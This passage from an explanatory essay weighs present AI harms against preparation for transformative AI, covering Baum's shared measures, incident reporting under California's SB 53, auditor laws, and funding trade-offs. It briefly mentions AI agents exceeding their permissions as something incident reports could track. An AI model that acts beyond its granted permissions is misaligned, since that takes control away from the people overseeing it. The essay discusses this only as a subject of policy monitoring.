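Attention to present harms might also delay preparation for transformative AI. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* observed that talk of extinction had faded since 2023, as people began to use AI for work, school and planning children's parties. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticises left-wing commentators who treat advanced AI as science fiction. These commentators may have good reasons to dislike AI, but they cannot influence it if they ignore it.

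Delaying preparation for transformative AI could be harmful because the work takes time. If transformative AI had a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, a two-year delay would leave about a 10 per cent chance that it arrived before the work had started. The harm from delaying action on present problems is more certain, since people are already suffering from them.

However, this reverse argument has the same gap as the original, because nobody has shown that campaigns against bias or job losses took anything from work on transformative AI. The centre attributes the lull to everyday use of AI, not to those campaigns. The lull also ended abruptly in September, when Evan Hubinger's post about extinction got more than 37 million views within two days. Public attention seems to depend more on the news than on either camp, which makes it a poor basis for work that takes years.

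### Measures that serve both sides

Baum suggests that presentists and futurists stop arguing over which effects matter most and support measures that both want. He proposes three kinds:

- **Social norms:** Encourage AI researchers to care about how their work affects society. Baum would start with familiar problems such as discrimination, and expects the norms to last as the systems become more advanced.
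- **Technical research:** Study problems that occur in both present and future systems. His example is a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on preventing AI from doing unintended harm.
- **Policy:** Use today's problems to train officials and build institutions that can deal with later ones, and word laws broadly enough to survive changes in technology.

The hope about norms now looks the least likely to come true. Baum was writing about a research community, but companies now build the most advanced systems, and commercial pressure can override what their researchers think is right.

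Loi and colleagues doubt that cooperation can work while one side treats extinction as categorically more important than any present harm. But the two sides can support a joint measure without agreeing on how much each harm matters, as long as each prefers it to no measure.

One such measure is incident reporting, which California introduced in 2025 through SB 53. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force asked an official to set up a federal system. Reports of chatbots giving dangerous advice to teenagers would help protect people now, while reports of agents exceeding their permissions could show whether that problem grows as models improve. But the system has to accept both kinds of report to serve both purposes, and SB 53's reporting threshold is too high to cover even the attack on Hugging Face.

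Independent assessment could also help with both present harms and future risks. In 2026, Newsom signed laws on outside assessment of AI systems and a register of auditors. These laws could give California people who know how to examine an AI system and report honestly on it. The same people could check hiring software for bias this year and an AI company's internal agents later.

Some alliances are less stable because their members support the same policy for different reasons. According to LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*, Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, all support a moratorium on building data centres. Sanders has warned of massive job losses and Yudkowsky of extinction. They could campaign together for a moratorium and then disagree about when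 to lift it, since a generous programme for displaced workers might satisfy Sanders but would not reassure Yudkowsky.

### Where the two sides still compete

The two sides still have to compete for grants, because a foundation cannot spend the same dollar on both research into controlling very capable AI and projects by teachers and workers who are dealing with AI now. The $36 million that supports Redwood Research is more than three times the size of Humanity AI's $10 million round.

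Suppose the control research lowered the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by one in 100,000. It would save 100 lives on average, at $360,000 each. The community projects might save far fewer lives but protect thousands of people from unfair treatment at work. Loi and colleagues would reject the comparison, because they do not think a benefit to some people can simply outweigh a violation of other people's rights. A foundation that agreed with them could reserve part of its budget for present harms before estimating any lives saved, but the two sides would still have to bargain over how much to reserve.
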